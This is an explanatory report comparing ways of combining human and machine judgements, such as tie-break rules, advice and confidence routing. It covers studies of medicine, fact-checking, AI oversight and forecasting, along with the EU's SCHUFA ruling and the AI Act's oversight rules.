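The pooled lead was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. This figure depends heavily on the rearrest predictions, which make up more than half of the cases and had the second-largest lead. If each dataset counts equally, the average lead is 3.4 points. In four datasets (headlines, biopsies, beer reviews and the less experienced endoscopists), the interval for the lead includes zero. The evidence for the rule therefore comes more from the consistent direction of the leads across ten datasets than from the size of any one lead.

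### What happens to 100 cases

In the pooled results, the machine was right on an average of 77 cases in every 100, including 21 that the human got wrong. The human was right on 13 that the machine got wrong. The table shows the final decisions in these cases, assuming that nobody changes an answer that matches the machine's.

| Who was right at first | Cases | Right with advice | Right with the tie-break rule | Right if the machine always decides |
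|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the machine | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 | 21 |
| Only the human | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73.5 | 77.0 | 77 |

People given the machine's advice mostly kept their own answers. They switched only 34% of the time when the machine was right and they were wrong, and kept their answers 80% of the time when the reverse was true. They ended up right in about 17.5 of the 34 disagreements, where choosing at random would have given 17.

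The second person in the tie-break rule never saw the machine's answer, but agreed with it in 71% of the cases where the machine was right and the first person was wrong. When the first person was right and the machine was wrong, the second person agreed with the first 47% of the time, because cases the machine gets wrong also tend to be hard for people. The rule settled about 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly.

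The tie-break rule is therefore worse than advised people at stopping the machine's errors. Of the 13 machine errors that the first person avoided, about 7 became final under the rule, compared with fewer than 3 under advice. The rule was more accurate overall because the machine was right in most of the disagreements, and the second person confirmed its right answers twice as often as advised people accepted them. If the machine's errors were much more harmful than people's, advice could be the better choice despite its lower accuracy.

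### Did the rule beat the machine?

Always following the machine would also settle 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly, so the tie-break rule only matched the machine on the pooled figures.

The individual datasets differed. Berger and colleagues report that where advised people did worse than the machine, the tie-break rule narrowed the gap, and where advised people did better than the machine, the rule extended their lead. Their other figures indicate on which side some of the datasets fall:

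- **Book reviews: the rule beat the machine.** Unaided people were right on 88% of the reviews and the machine on 84%, and they disagreed on 22%. In 100 reviews, a typical person was therefore right on 13 of the machine's 16 errors and wrong on 9 of its 84 right answers. Two people would both catch at least 10 of the errors (81% × 81% × 16), and would wrongly overrule the machine at most 9 times.
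- **Fake hotel reviews: the machine beat the rule.** Unaided people were right only 51% of the time, and the machine 87%. The tie-break formula gives about 70%.
- **Deepfakes: the machine probably beat the rule.** In their earlier test on six datasets, Berger and colleagues used the same 54 videos and the same program with a different group of people, and the program alone was more accurate.
- **Headlines: the rule probably beat the machine.** The machine was right on only 52% of the headlines, partly because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. Two people who agree don't have to be very reliable to improve on that.

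For the other six datasets, the answer also depends on how often two people make the same mistake on a case the machine gets right, so the machine's accuracy and the rate of disagreement aren't enough to determine it.

### A model of advice-taking

Berger and colleagues built a model to explain when advised people could catch up with the tie-break rule. If pH is the human's accuracy and pM the machine's, an advised person's accuracy is

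pH·pM + pH(1 − pM)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)pM·HR

HR and FAR are the shares of right and wrong advice, respectively, that people accept when it contradicts their own answer. The three terms cover the cases where the human and the computer are both right from the start, where the human rightly rejects the computer's advice, and where the human rightly accepts it.

The two rates depend on the person's discrimination of advice (d′) and her *response bias*, c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)], which measures a general reluctance to take advice. A positive c means that she tends to reject advice, and a negative c means that she tends to accept it.

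The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, so people discriminated poorly and were reluctant to accept advice. The next table shows how, under the model, either d′ or c would have to change for advised people to match the tie-break rule on the 34 disagreements.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Settled correctly, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised people, as observed | 34% | 20% | 17.5 |
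| Same discrimination, less reluctance (c = −0.5) | 76% | 61% | 21 |
| Same reluctance, better discrimination (d′ = 1.05) | 46% | 12% | 21 |
| Second person in the tie-break rule | 71% | 53% | 21 |

For the second person, "accepted" means giving the same answer as the machine without having seen it. On the pooled figures, that person was only slightly better than the advised person at separating the machine's right answers from its wrong ones (d′ of 0.48 against 0.43). The rule did better on average mainly because the advised person was reluctant to accept the machine's answers, and so agreed with it less often than the second person did. Berger and colleagues emphasise poor discrimination as well as reluctance, and better discrimination would certainly help.

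With the fake hotel reviews, the machine was far more accurate than the people, who could have matched or beaten the rule just by accepting more of the machine's advice. With the book reviews, both were accurate, and people were about as willing to accept advice as to reject it. To match the rule there, they would have had to get much better at telling good advice from bad.

The model correctly identified the more accurate arrangement in 37 of 41 comparisons, which included separate tests of explained advice and of people with different levels of skill. The researchers took the accuracies and acceptance rates from the same data, so the result shows only that the model describes the data well, not that it can forecast how a new group of people will use advice.

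Some of the acceptance rates are also uncertain. In six datasets, the same people had answered with and without advice, so the researchers could count how often they switched. In the other four, they compared separate advised and unadvised groups. When everyone in the unadvised group already agreed with the machine, the researchers recorded an acceptance rate of zero, although there was no disagreement. This makes people look more reluctant to accept advice than they were, but it doesn't affect the comparison of overall accuracy.

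### When the machine explains its answers

Four of the datasets also include tests of explanations, in 16 versions that add 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. An explanation might highlight the words that most influenced the machine's answer, or mark the features of a skin lesion that suggested melanoma. Berger and colleagues found the tie-break rule more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three.

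The 11 wins are weaker evidence than they first appear. In three of them, people judging hotel reviews saw highlighted words, a heatmap or similar examples, but not the machine's answer. The rule had that answer, so its lead of more than 10 points is little evidence about explained advice. In seven others, all on beer and book reviews, the interval for the lead includes zero. The clearest win is the remaining one, in which dermatologists diagnosing melanoma did no better with explanations than with plain advice, and the tie-break rule was about 3 points ahead of them.

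All three losses came from the fake hotel reviews, where a second person is right 51% of the time, which is close to chance. The rule's largest loss, 6 points, came when people saw the machine's answer together with a statement of its accuracy. This fits the model, since people who know a machine is far better than they are have good reason to overcome their reluctance.

### Who should break the tie

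In the studies where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues also divided them into three equal groups by unaided accuracy. The table shows how many points the tie-break rule gained or lost compared with giving the first person advice.

| First person | Weak tie-breaker | Average tie-breaker | Strong tie-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Average | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
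| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

A strong tie-breaker helped everyone, but with a weak one the rule did slightly worse than advice. Only a minority of cases need a second person, so a hospital could have junior doctors answer first and save its senior doctors for the disagreements.

The differences between the columns are probably too large, because the researchers ranked people by their unaided answers and then used those same answers in the simulation. Someone who got lucky on 15 skin lesions would count as a strong tie-breaker, and the simulation would then use those lucky answers to break ties.

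### Objections to the comparison

The tie-break rule used more human work than advice did. It took between 1.20 and 1.49 people per case, whereas advised people decided each case alone. Some of the rule's lead may come from the additional person. A stricter test would put the same human effort into advice, for example by asking a second advised person to decide whenever the first rejects the machine's answer. Berger and colleagues did not test this.

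They acknowledge that this takes extra judgements, and whether the gain justifies them depends on the task. In most of the datasets, getting one more right answer would take about 7 to 10 extra judgements, which could be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis. For the beer reviews, it would take more than 100.

The other main objection is that nobody worked under the tie-break rule. The second person judged ordinary cases in the usual way. A real tie-breaker would know that every case was a disagreement, would see unusually difficult cases, and might guess which answer came from the machine. The first person might also take less care, knowing that someone else would settle any disagreement. The British screening study mentioned earlier used real arbitrators, who overruled some of the program's correct warnings.

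In the rearrest data, the researchers used only the version in which people committed to a prediction before they saw the machine's. The same order made veterinary radiologists accept less advice, so with an accurate machine, showing the advice from the start might have reduced the tie-break rule's lead.

These objections limit the result to a comparison between one unassisted rule and one common form of advice, but none of them reverses it. The machine alone is still the harder standard to beat, and three studies of people overseeing AI systems used that standard.

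### Fact-checking: a gain over the machine

AI developers need people to check their systems' output, both to train the systems and to catch harmful behaviour. This gets harder as the systems improve, so researchers want to know whether people and AI programs can check the output better together.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) tested both arrangements at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. A fact-checking program searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its answer was its most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched that answer.

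The program was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually, and a majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right on 80.6%. The researchers used routing, keeping the program's answer when its confidence was above 62% and using the people's vote otherwise. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, significantly higher than the program's accuracy alone.

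Routing sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people. Their vote was right on 71.3% of these, while the program was right on 60.5%. That difference amounts to about 30 more right answers, or 1.6% of all the sentences, and accounts for the whole gain from routing. Routing worked because people were better than the program on the sentences where the program was unsure, although they were worse overall.

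The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the reported gain may be slightly too high. However, routing did better than the program at a range of cut-offs, and it helped again when they repeated the test later with more practised people.

### Two broader tests: almost no gain

*Human-AI Complementarity* covers a single task. In May 2026, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tried the same approach on 1,886 questions from nine sources, including science problems, long texts, factual searches and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving its user. It used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers left one source out of the routing test because the model was right on 98.3% of that source's questions, and they measured the results on 952 of the remaining questions.

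| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Majority of people | 49.9% |
| Machine | 68.9% |
| Best routing | 69.3% |
| Ceiling | about 78% |

The 0.4-point gain is four more correct answers out of 952. The researchers estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with no gain. The ceiling is about 78% because people were right and the machine was wrong in 8.9% of cases. Routing achieved less than a twentieth of that possible 8.9-point gain.

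In October, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) published a larger test in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They chose tasks that resemble real oversight and left out many existing tests on which AI models already got nearly every answer right. Their 3,957 items include questions about whether an AI's message is deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and which of two replies a user would prefer. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and combined the answers of three people on each item.

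People and machine were closer in accuracy here. Unaided groups of three were right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was right on 65.3%. Only the groups were right on 12.7% of the items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. The correlation between people's errors and the models' errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Adding people to a model therefore offered more room for improvement than adding the other model.

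Routing achieved little of that possible improvement. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–machine pairing. For each, they chose the routing method that did best on the test items, which favours routing. On average, that method still scored 0.3 points below the better of the two judges.

Across all 3,163 test items together, however, routing between Sonnet and unaided people was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The two results differ because the average of −0.3 compares routing with whichever judge was better on each dataset. On the robot instructions, for example, routing raised accuracy from Sonnet's 78.3% to 79.3%, but people alone were right 84.7% of the time. An organisation that knew this would use people for that task, but one that had to apply a single method to every task would gain about a percentage point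 from routing.

### Why routing worked on one task and not on others

In the fact-checking study, the doubtful sentences were easier for people than for the program, but in the study with GPT-5-mini, the doubtful questions were hard for both. On the 122 test questions about which the model was least confident, the model was right 37.7% of the time and a majority of people 35.2%. The ceiling on these questions was 53.3%, but handing them all to people would have lowered the score.

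On the deception tasks in that study, the model's confidence also did not predict its errors, and Shi and colleagues found confident errors in the robot tasks. In one group of tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. But Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times the researchers asked. Routing by this consistency kept Sonnet's answer in 39 cases where people would have corrected it.

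Shi and colleagues also tested routing questions by their content. They gave a language model written rules about which questions suit people, based on the earlier study's findings. On average, the model's choices were no better than always using the machine. The strengths of people and machines in one set of tasks apparently didn't carry over to another.

Both broader studies do reproduce the fact-checking result on the task most like it, answering factual questions that a web search can settle. Routing raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on these questions from 86.7% to 88.3%, and Sonnet's from 81.2% to 86.2%, when people alone were right on 80.4%. Gemini was already right on 89.2% of the same questions, and routing added at most 0.4 points. This suggests that routing can work where people can look up an answer and the machine's uncertainty is a useful sign of error, but that the benefit shrinks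 as the machine becomes more accurate relative to people.

The ceilings also overstate what a better router could achieve. Many of the oversight tasks offer only two answers, so people must have guessed correctly on some of the 12.7% of items that only they got right.

These results are consistent with the ten-dataset comparison, although the main findings look different. The tie-break rule beat advised people by 4.45 points, but those people did worse than the machine on average, and the pooled gain over the machine was about zero. An outside combination can avoid the losses caused by people's reluctance to take advice, but may not produce much complementarity.

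### Giving the people help as well

An organisation can also combine the two arrangements by sending doubtful cases to people and showing them the machine's advice. This helps only if they can still correct the machine's mistakes after seeing its advice.

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

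| | Unaided people | With Sonnet's candidate answers | Unaided people | With Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right when that model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Right overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Ceiling with that model | 78.0% | about 72% | 76.6% | about 71% |

With the machine's help, people's overall accuracy hardly changed. They did better on items the machine got right, where a router gains nothing from them, but they corrected far fewer of the machine's errors. The help therefore lowered the highest accuracy a router could reach by five or six points. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but one of its lower-ranked candidates was correct, people seldom picked the correct one. In the deception task, they picked it in 11% of such cases.

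Shi and colleagues caution that they did not randomly assign people to conditions, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The assistants also had no web search, while the models in the comparison could search on two of the datasets. This difference probably explains part of a 26-point drop on factual questions among people who saw Sonnet's candidates.

Assistance may harm accuracy less when it omits the machine's conclusion. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance on the 280 doubtful sentences. Individuals without assistance were right 69.3% of the time. The only significant improvement was among people who saw the program's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. They were right 73.3% of the time.

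| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| People who saw only the evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Showing people the program's verdict and reasoning helped more when the program was right, raising their accuracy to about 85%, but made them significantly less accurate when it was wrong. A majority vote of people who saw only the evidence was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. Routing those sentences to this group raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing them to unaided people.

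When the researchers returned to the same pool of people, who by then had more practice, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing to unaided people still beat the program alone, at 90.3%, but the evidence no longer improved their answers. Showing people the program's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

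## Choosing where the combination should happen

An outside rule and an advised person are often about equally accurate. But the choice between them affects who answers for a mistake and whether, in a few years, staff will still be able to judge cases without help.

### Who made the decision?

Suppose a radiologist judges a woman's scan normal, a program gives it a high score, and the formula that combines the two results in her being recalled for more tests. The radiologist would not have recalled her, and whoever fitted the formula never saw the scan. Responsibility for the decision falls most naturally on the hospital, because its managers adopted the formula and can change it. But no one has looked at the scan and concluded that she needs more tests.

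In an advised decision, one person looks at the scan and signs the report, but her signature means little if she follows the program in nearly every case.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar situation in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The company explained its method only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and added that its customers made the actual decisions.

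The case concerned Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them significantly. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU ruled that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Article 22 forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

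The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it lacked the information. The CJEU interprets EU law but leaves the dispute to the national court.

Putting a person at the end of a process therefore doesn't always make the result a human decision. The ruling doesn't specify how often that person must depart from the score. It also concerns a score that one company passes to another, which is different from a hospital running its own program.

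A person who almost always agrees with the computer may still be using their own judgement. Suppose two loan officers each follow the score in 98 cases out of 100. One studies every file and finds two bad scores, while the other barely looks and departs from the score twice by mistake. The bank could tell them apart by recording their own answers before they see the score. If an officer's first answers match the score in 95 cases, most of the agreement comes from her own judgement. The bank could also add test files with deliberately wrong scores and count how many each officer catches.

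Outside combination can also leave the human with no influence. A formula that receives only two yes-or-no answers may always return the answer of the more accurate judge. If that judge is the machine, the person votes on every case but never changes a result. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't settle whether such a decision is "solely" automated. A decision made under the tie-break rule is easier to defend as not solely automated, because at least one person has independently reached every final answer.

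### Human oversight under the AI Act

The current text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and override it in any particular situation.

The Act doesn't prescribe where the judgements should be combined, but in practice it may turn outside combination into advice. A doctor who sees a formula's answer and can reverse it is being advised, and she may reject good answers as well as bad ones. A hospital can keep her power to override but ask her to record a reason each time, so that it can later check whether her overrides helped.

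Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't cover relying too little on it, which was the more common mistake in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues compared. Warning people only about over-reliance could make them even more reluctant to accept good advice.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum work is exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

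This is a version of the "both must say yes" rule. If each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and they err independently, only 4% get through. If each confirms 90% of true matches, 81% get through. Their errors may not be independent, though, because both checkers know that the system has found a match, and false matches seemed to mislead people in Carragher and Hancock's experiments.

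These oversight rules do not apply yet. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, signed in July 2026, sets two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring and software that sorts job applications as examples of high-risk uses.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

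Systems already in use before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, one reason for the postponement was that the technical standards were not ready. The GDPR already applies, so organisations have to take account of the SCHUFA ruling now.

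### Complementarity as evidence of a reliable process

A patient usually can't check a diagnosis herself, so she has to decide whether to trust the process that produced it. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) use this situation in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* to explain why complementarity matters. They start from *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives right answers. On their account, a person and a machine that work together under a fixed procedure form a single process, and the patient is justified in accepting their diagnosis if that process is reliable for the task.

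Evidence of reliability can come from the pair's past performance, how well the procedure meets the standards of the field, and the institution's practices, such as training, audits and control of software updates. A record of beating both the human alone and the machine alone is part of the evidence about performance, but it is *defeasible*, meaning other evidence can outweigh it.

Ferrario and colleagues don't think complementarity is necessary for reliability. If a machine never makes a mistake, no pair can beat it, but a person who always follows it is still reliable. Complementarity isn't sufficient either, since a poor judge and a poor machine may do better together than alone and still do badly.

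They also warn against using complementarity as the only standard. Nobody can measure it until the outcomes are known, and it doesn't reflect how large the gain is or how much work it requires. An overall gain can also hide harm to one group. Suppose a new procedure raises accuracy by 3 points on 900 ordinary scans and lowers it by 10 points on 100 scans of dense tissue. It gives 17 more right answers in total, but women with dense tissue are worse off.

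One objection is that a patient who knows how often the pair is right gains little from comparing it with each member alone. Suppose one clinic's pair is right 65% of the time, while its members alone are right 60% and 62% of the time. Another clinic's pair is right 96% of the time, but its machine alone would be right 97%. Only the 65% pair shows complementarity, yet the patient has much better reason to believe the 96% pair. Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity also supports the claim that the process would have been less reliable if either member had worked alone. This is a reason for a hospital to use the pair, but it gives the patient little extra reason to believe her diagnosis.

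It is also unclear which record she should consult. Her diagnosis can be described as the work of radiologists using this program, of one particular radiologist, or of that radiologist reading dense tissue, and the accuracy may differ for each description. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*. Ferrario and colleagues define the process by its task, machine and procedure, and let the qualified person vary. That makes the process easier to study, but it doesn't help a patient whose radiologist is worse than average.

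If their account is right, outside rules have a modest advantage. A formula keeps the same weights, so its record remains good evidence until one of the judges or the mix of cases changes. An advised person may weigh the same advice differently when she is tired or has recently made a mistake, and she may also improve with practice. Either way, the hospital has to keep checking her record.

### Does regular advice weaken unaided judgement?

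Both arrangements depend on people who can judge cases well themselves. An outside rule combines their independent answers with the machine's, while someone advised by the machine has to be skilled enough to notice when it is wrong.

The best-known evidence that advice may erode this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it.

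According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. For instance, patients may have differed between the two periods, or doctors may have used AI for the cases where they expected to find more. The review found direct evidence of such a loss in only this study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on research by Okumura and colleagues, takes the opposite view and calls their results reassuring.

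AI also helps while it is in use. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (2026) covers 17,604 colonoscopies. Doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of examinations with AI and 27.3% without it, but most of the extra adenomas were very small, and detection of advanced adenomas did not increase significantly. A clinic that gained 2.2 percentage points with AI and lost 6.0 without it would have to use AI in about 73% of its colonoscopies to find more adenomas overall. The gain and the loss were measured in different doctors and neither study was randomised, so the 73% is only a rough estimate.

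A loss of skill would affect some combination methods more than others. The next table shows the results of the tie-break formula for a machine that is right 80% of the time, assuming independent errors.

| Accuracy of each human | Accuracy of the tie-break rule | Difference from the machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 86.3% | +6.3 points |
| 70% | 82.6% | +2.6 |
| 65% | 78.7% | −1.3 |

A ten-point fall in human accuracy turns a useful gain into a loss. Weighting by d′ is less sensitive to a decline in human performance. Suppose a person's d′ falls from 1.5 to 1.2 while the machine's stays at 2.0. The best combination's accuracy falls from 89.4% to 87.8%, still well above the machine's 84.1%. If nobody updates the weights, it falls only slightly further, to 87.7%.

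People might keep their skills better if they had to answer before seeing the machine's output, since they would practise unaided judgement on every case. Routing could weaken their skills if it leaves them too few cases to practise on. The Polish study can't confirm either idea, because it didn't compare different ways of combining the judgements.

### Does the weaker judge still add anything?

A machine may also overtake people who have lost no skill. Forecasting world events is a good example, because AI systems have improved quickly and people's abilities vary widely.

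In summer 2026, the blog Astral Codex Ten compared leading human forecasters with AI systems built for forecasting. In the latest completed Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. The blog concluded that the best people and the best systems were too close to tell apart.

Combining two forecasters of similar ability helps little if they make the same errors. Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 between people and GPT-5 on a general benchmark. At that correlation, averaging two equally good, unbiased forecasts would reduce the squared error by only 2%. If one forecaster's typical error were just 4% larger than the other's, including the weaker forecast would not help, whatever its weight. For social science experiments they found a correlation of 0.22, at which averaging two equally good forecasts would reduce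 the squared error by 39%.

The 0.96 may partly reflect events nobody could foresee, since a surprise makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, because so much of the remaining error is unavoidable. Even if they are right, combining human and AI forecasts may not help much, because both will contain the same unavoidable errors. If they are wrong and AI systems outperform people, people will contribute less unless they have information the systems lack.

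Less skilled forecasters may already have reached that point. In Berger and colleagues' test on ForecastBench questions, a 2024 language model did better alone than when two online participants could overrule it.

The cost of a human forecast matters too. Astral Codex Ten asked an AI forecasting system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system's answer, 7%, took five minutes and cost $8. A second system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. Averaging such similar answers changes almost nothing, while a team of superforecasters would, by the blog's estimate, take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. The human's most useful contribution here may have been noticing that the question was ambiguous.

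Any weights would also need frequent updates. The blog estimated that the best AI systems were about 5 points behind professional forecasters on Metaculus's scale and gaining 0.9 points a month. At that rate, they would catch up in about six months, so weights based on last year's results could favour the wrong judge.

### A worked choice: wrist X-rays at night

Suppose an emergency department wants to combine its doctors' readings of wrist X-rays with those of a program that looks for fractures. It has 1,000 past X-rays with known outcomes, half of which show a fracture. The doctors recorded their answers and confidence without seeing the program's output.

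| Who was right | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Both | 710 |
| Only the program | 140 |
| Only the doctor | 90 |
| Neither | 60 |

The doctors were right on 800 X-rays and the program on 850. They disagreed on 230, so the choice of method depends on how many of those each method would get right.

| Arrangement | Disagreements settled correctly | Right out of 1,000 | Extra readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor with advice | 120 | 830 | 0 |
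| Program alone | 140 | 850 | 0 |
| Tie-break by a second emergency doctor | 142 | 852 | 230 |
| Formula that weighs both judges' confidence | 162 | 872 | 0 |
| Tie-break by a specialist | 184 | 894 | 230 |

The figures for the advised doctor and the second emergency doctor assume that both would behave like the people in the ten-dataset comparison. The formula's figure assumes that the doctor's and the program's evidence follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.4, and that doctors can report the strength of their evidence precisely. Real doctors can't, so the true figure would be lower. The specialist's figure assumes that she is right on 80% of the disagreements.

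Based on these figures, the department should use the formula at night and have a specialist review the disagreements in the morning. A temporary splint can protect a doubtful wrist until then. The emergency doctor should see the formula's answer last and be able to override it, but should have to record why. This makes one doctor responsible for each night-time decision and lets the hospital check the overrides.

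Different facts would change the choice:

| If the department finds that | It should |
|---|---|
| It has no past X-rays with known outcomes | Use the tie-break rule, which needs no fitted weights, and start keeping records |
| Doctors always see the program's marks first | Hide the marks until they have answered, because otherwise it has no independent human judgement to combine |
| Doctors learn things from the patient that they can't pass on to the formula | Let the doctor decide with advice, if a trial shows that she beats the formula |
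| Treatment can't wait until morning | Rely on the formula or the advised doctor |
| Specialists are scarce or expensive | Use the formula alone, since the specialist adds 22 right answers for 230 readings, or about one for every 10 |

What the doctors learn from the patient is the hardest of these to judge in advance. A doctor who has pressed on the wrist knows exactly where it hurts. If she can record that in a form that can be entered into the formula, the formula can include it too. If not, she has an advantage, but to beat the formula she would have to settle more than 162 of the 230 disagreements correctly. She would settle 120 correctly if she used advice as people typically do.

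The department can test this by asking doctors to record a first answer, look at the program's answer and then make a final decision. It can calculate the formula's answers from the same records and compare them with the doctors' final decisions. If the two differ on 100 X-rays and one is right on fewer than about 20 more of them than the other, the difference could easily be due to chance.
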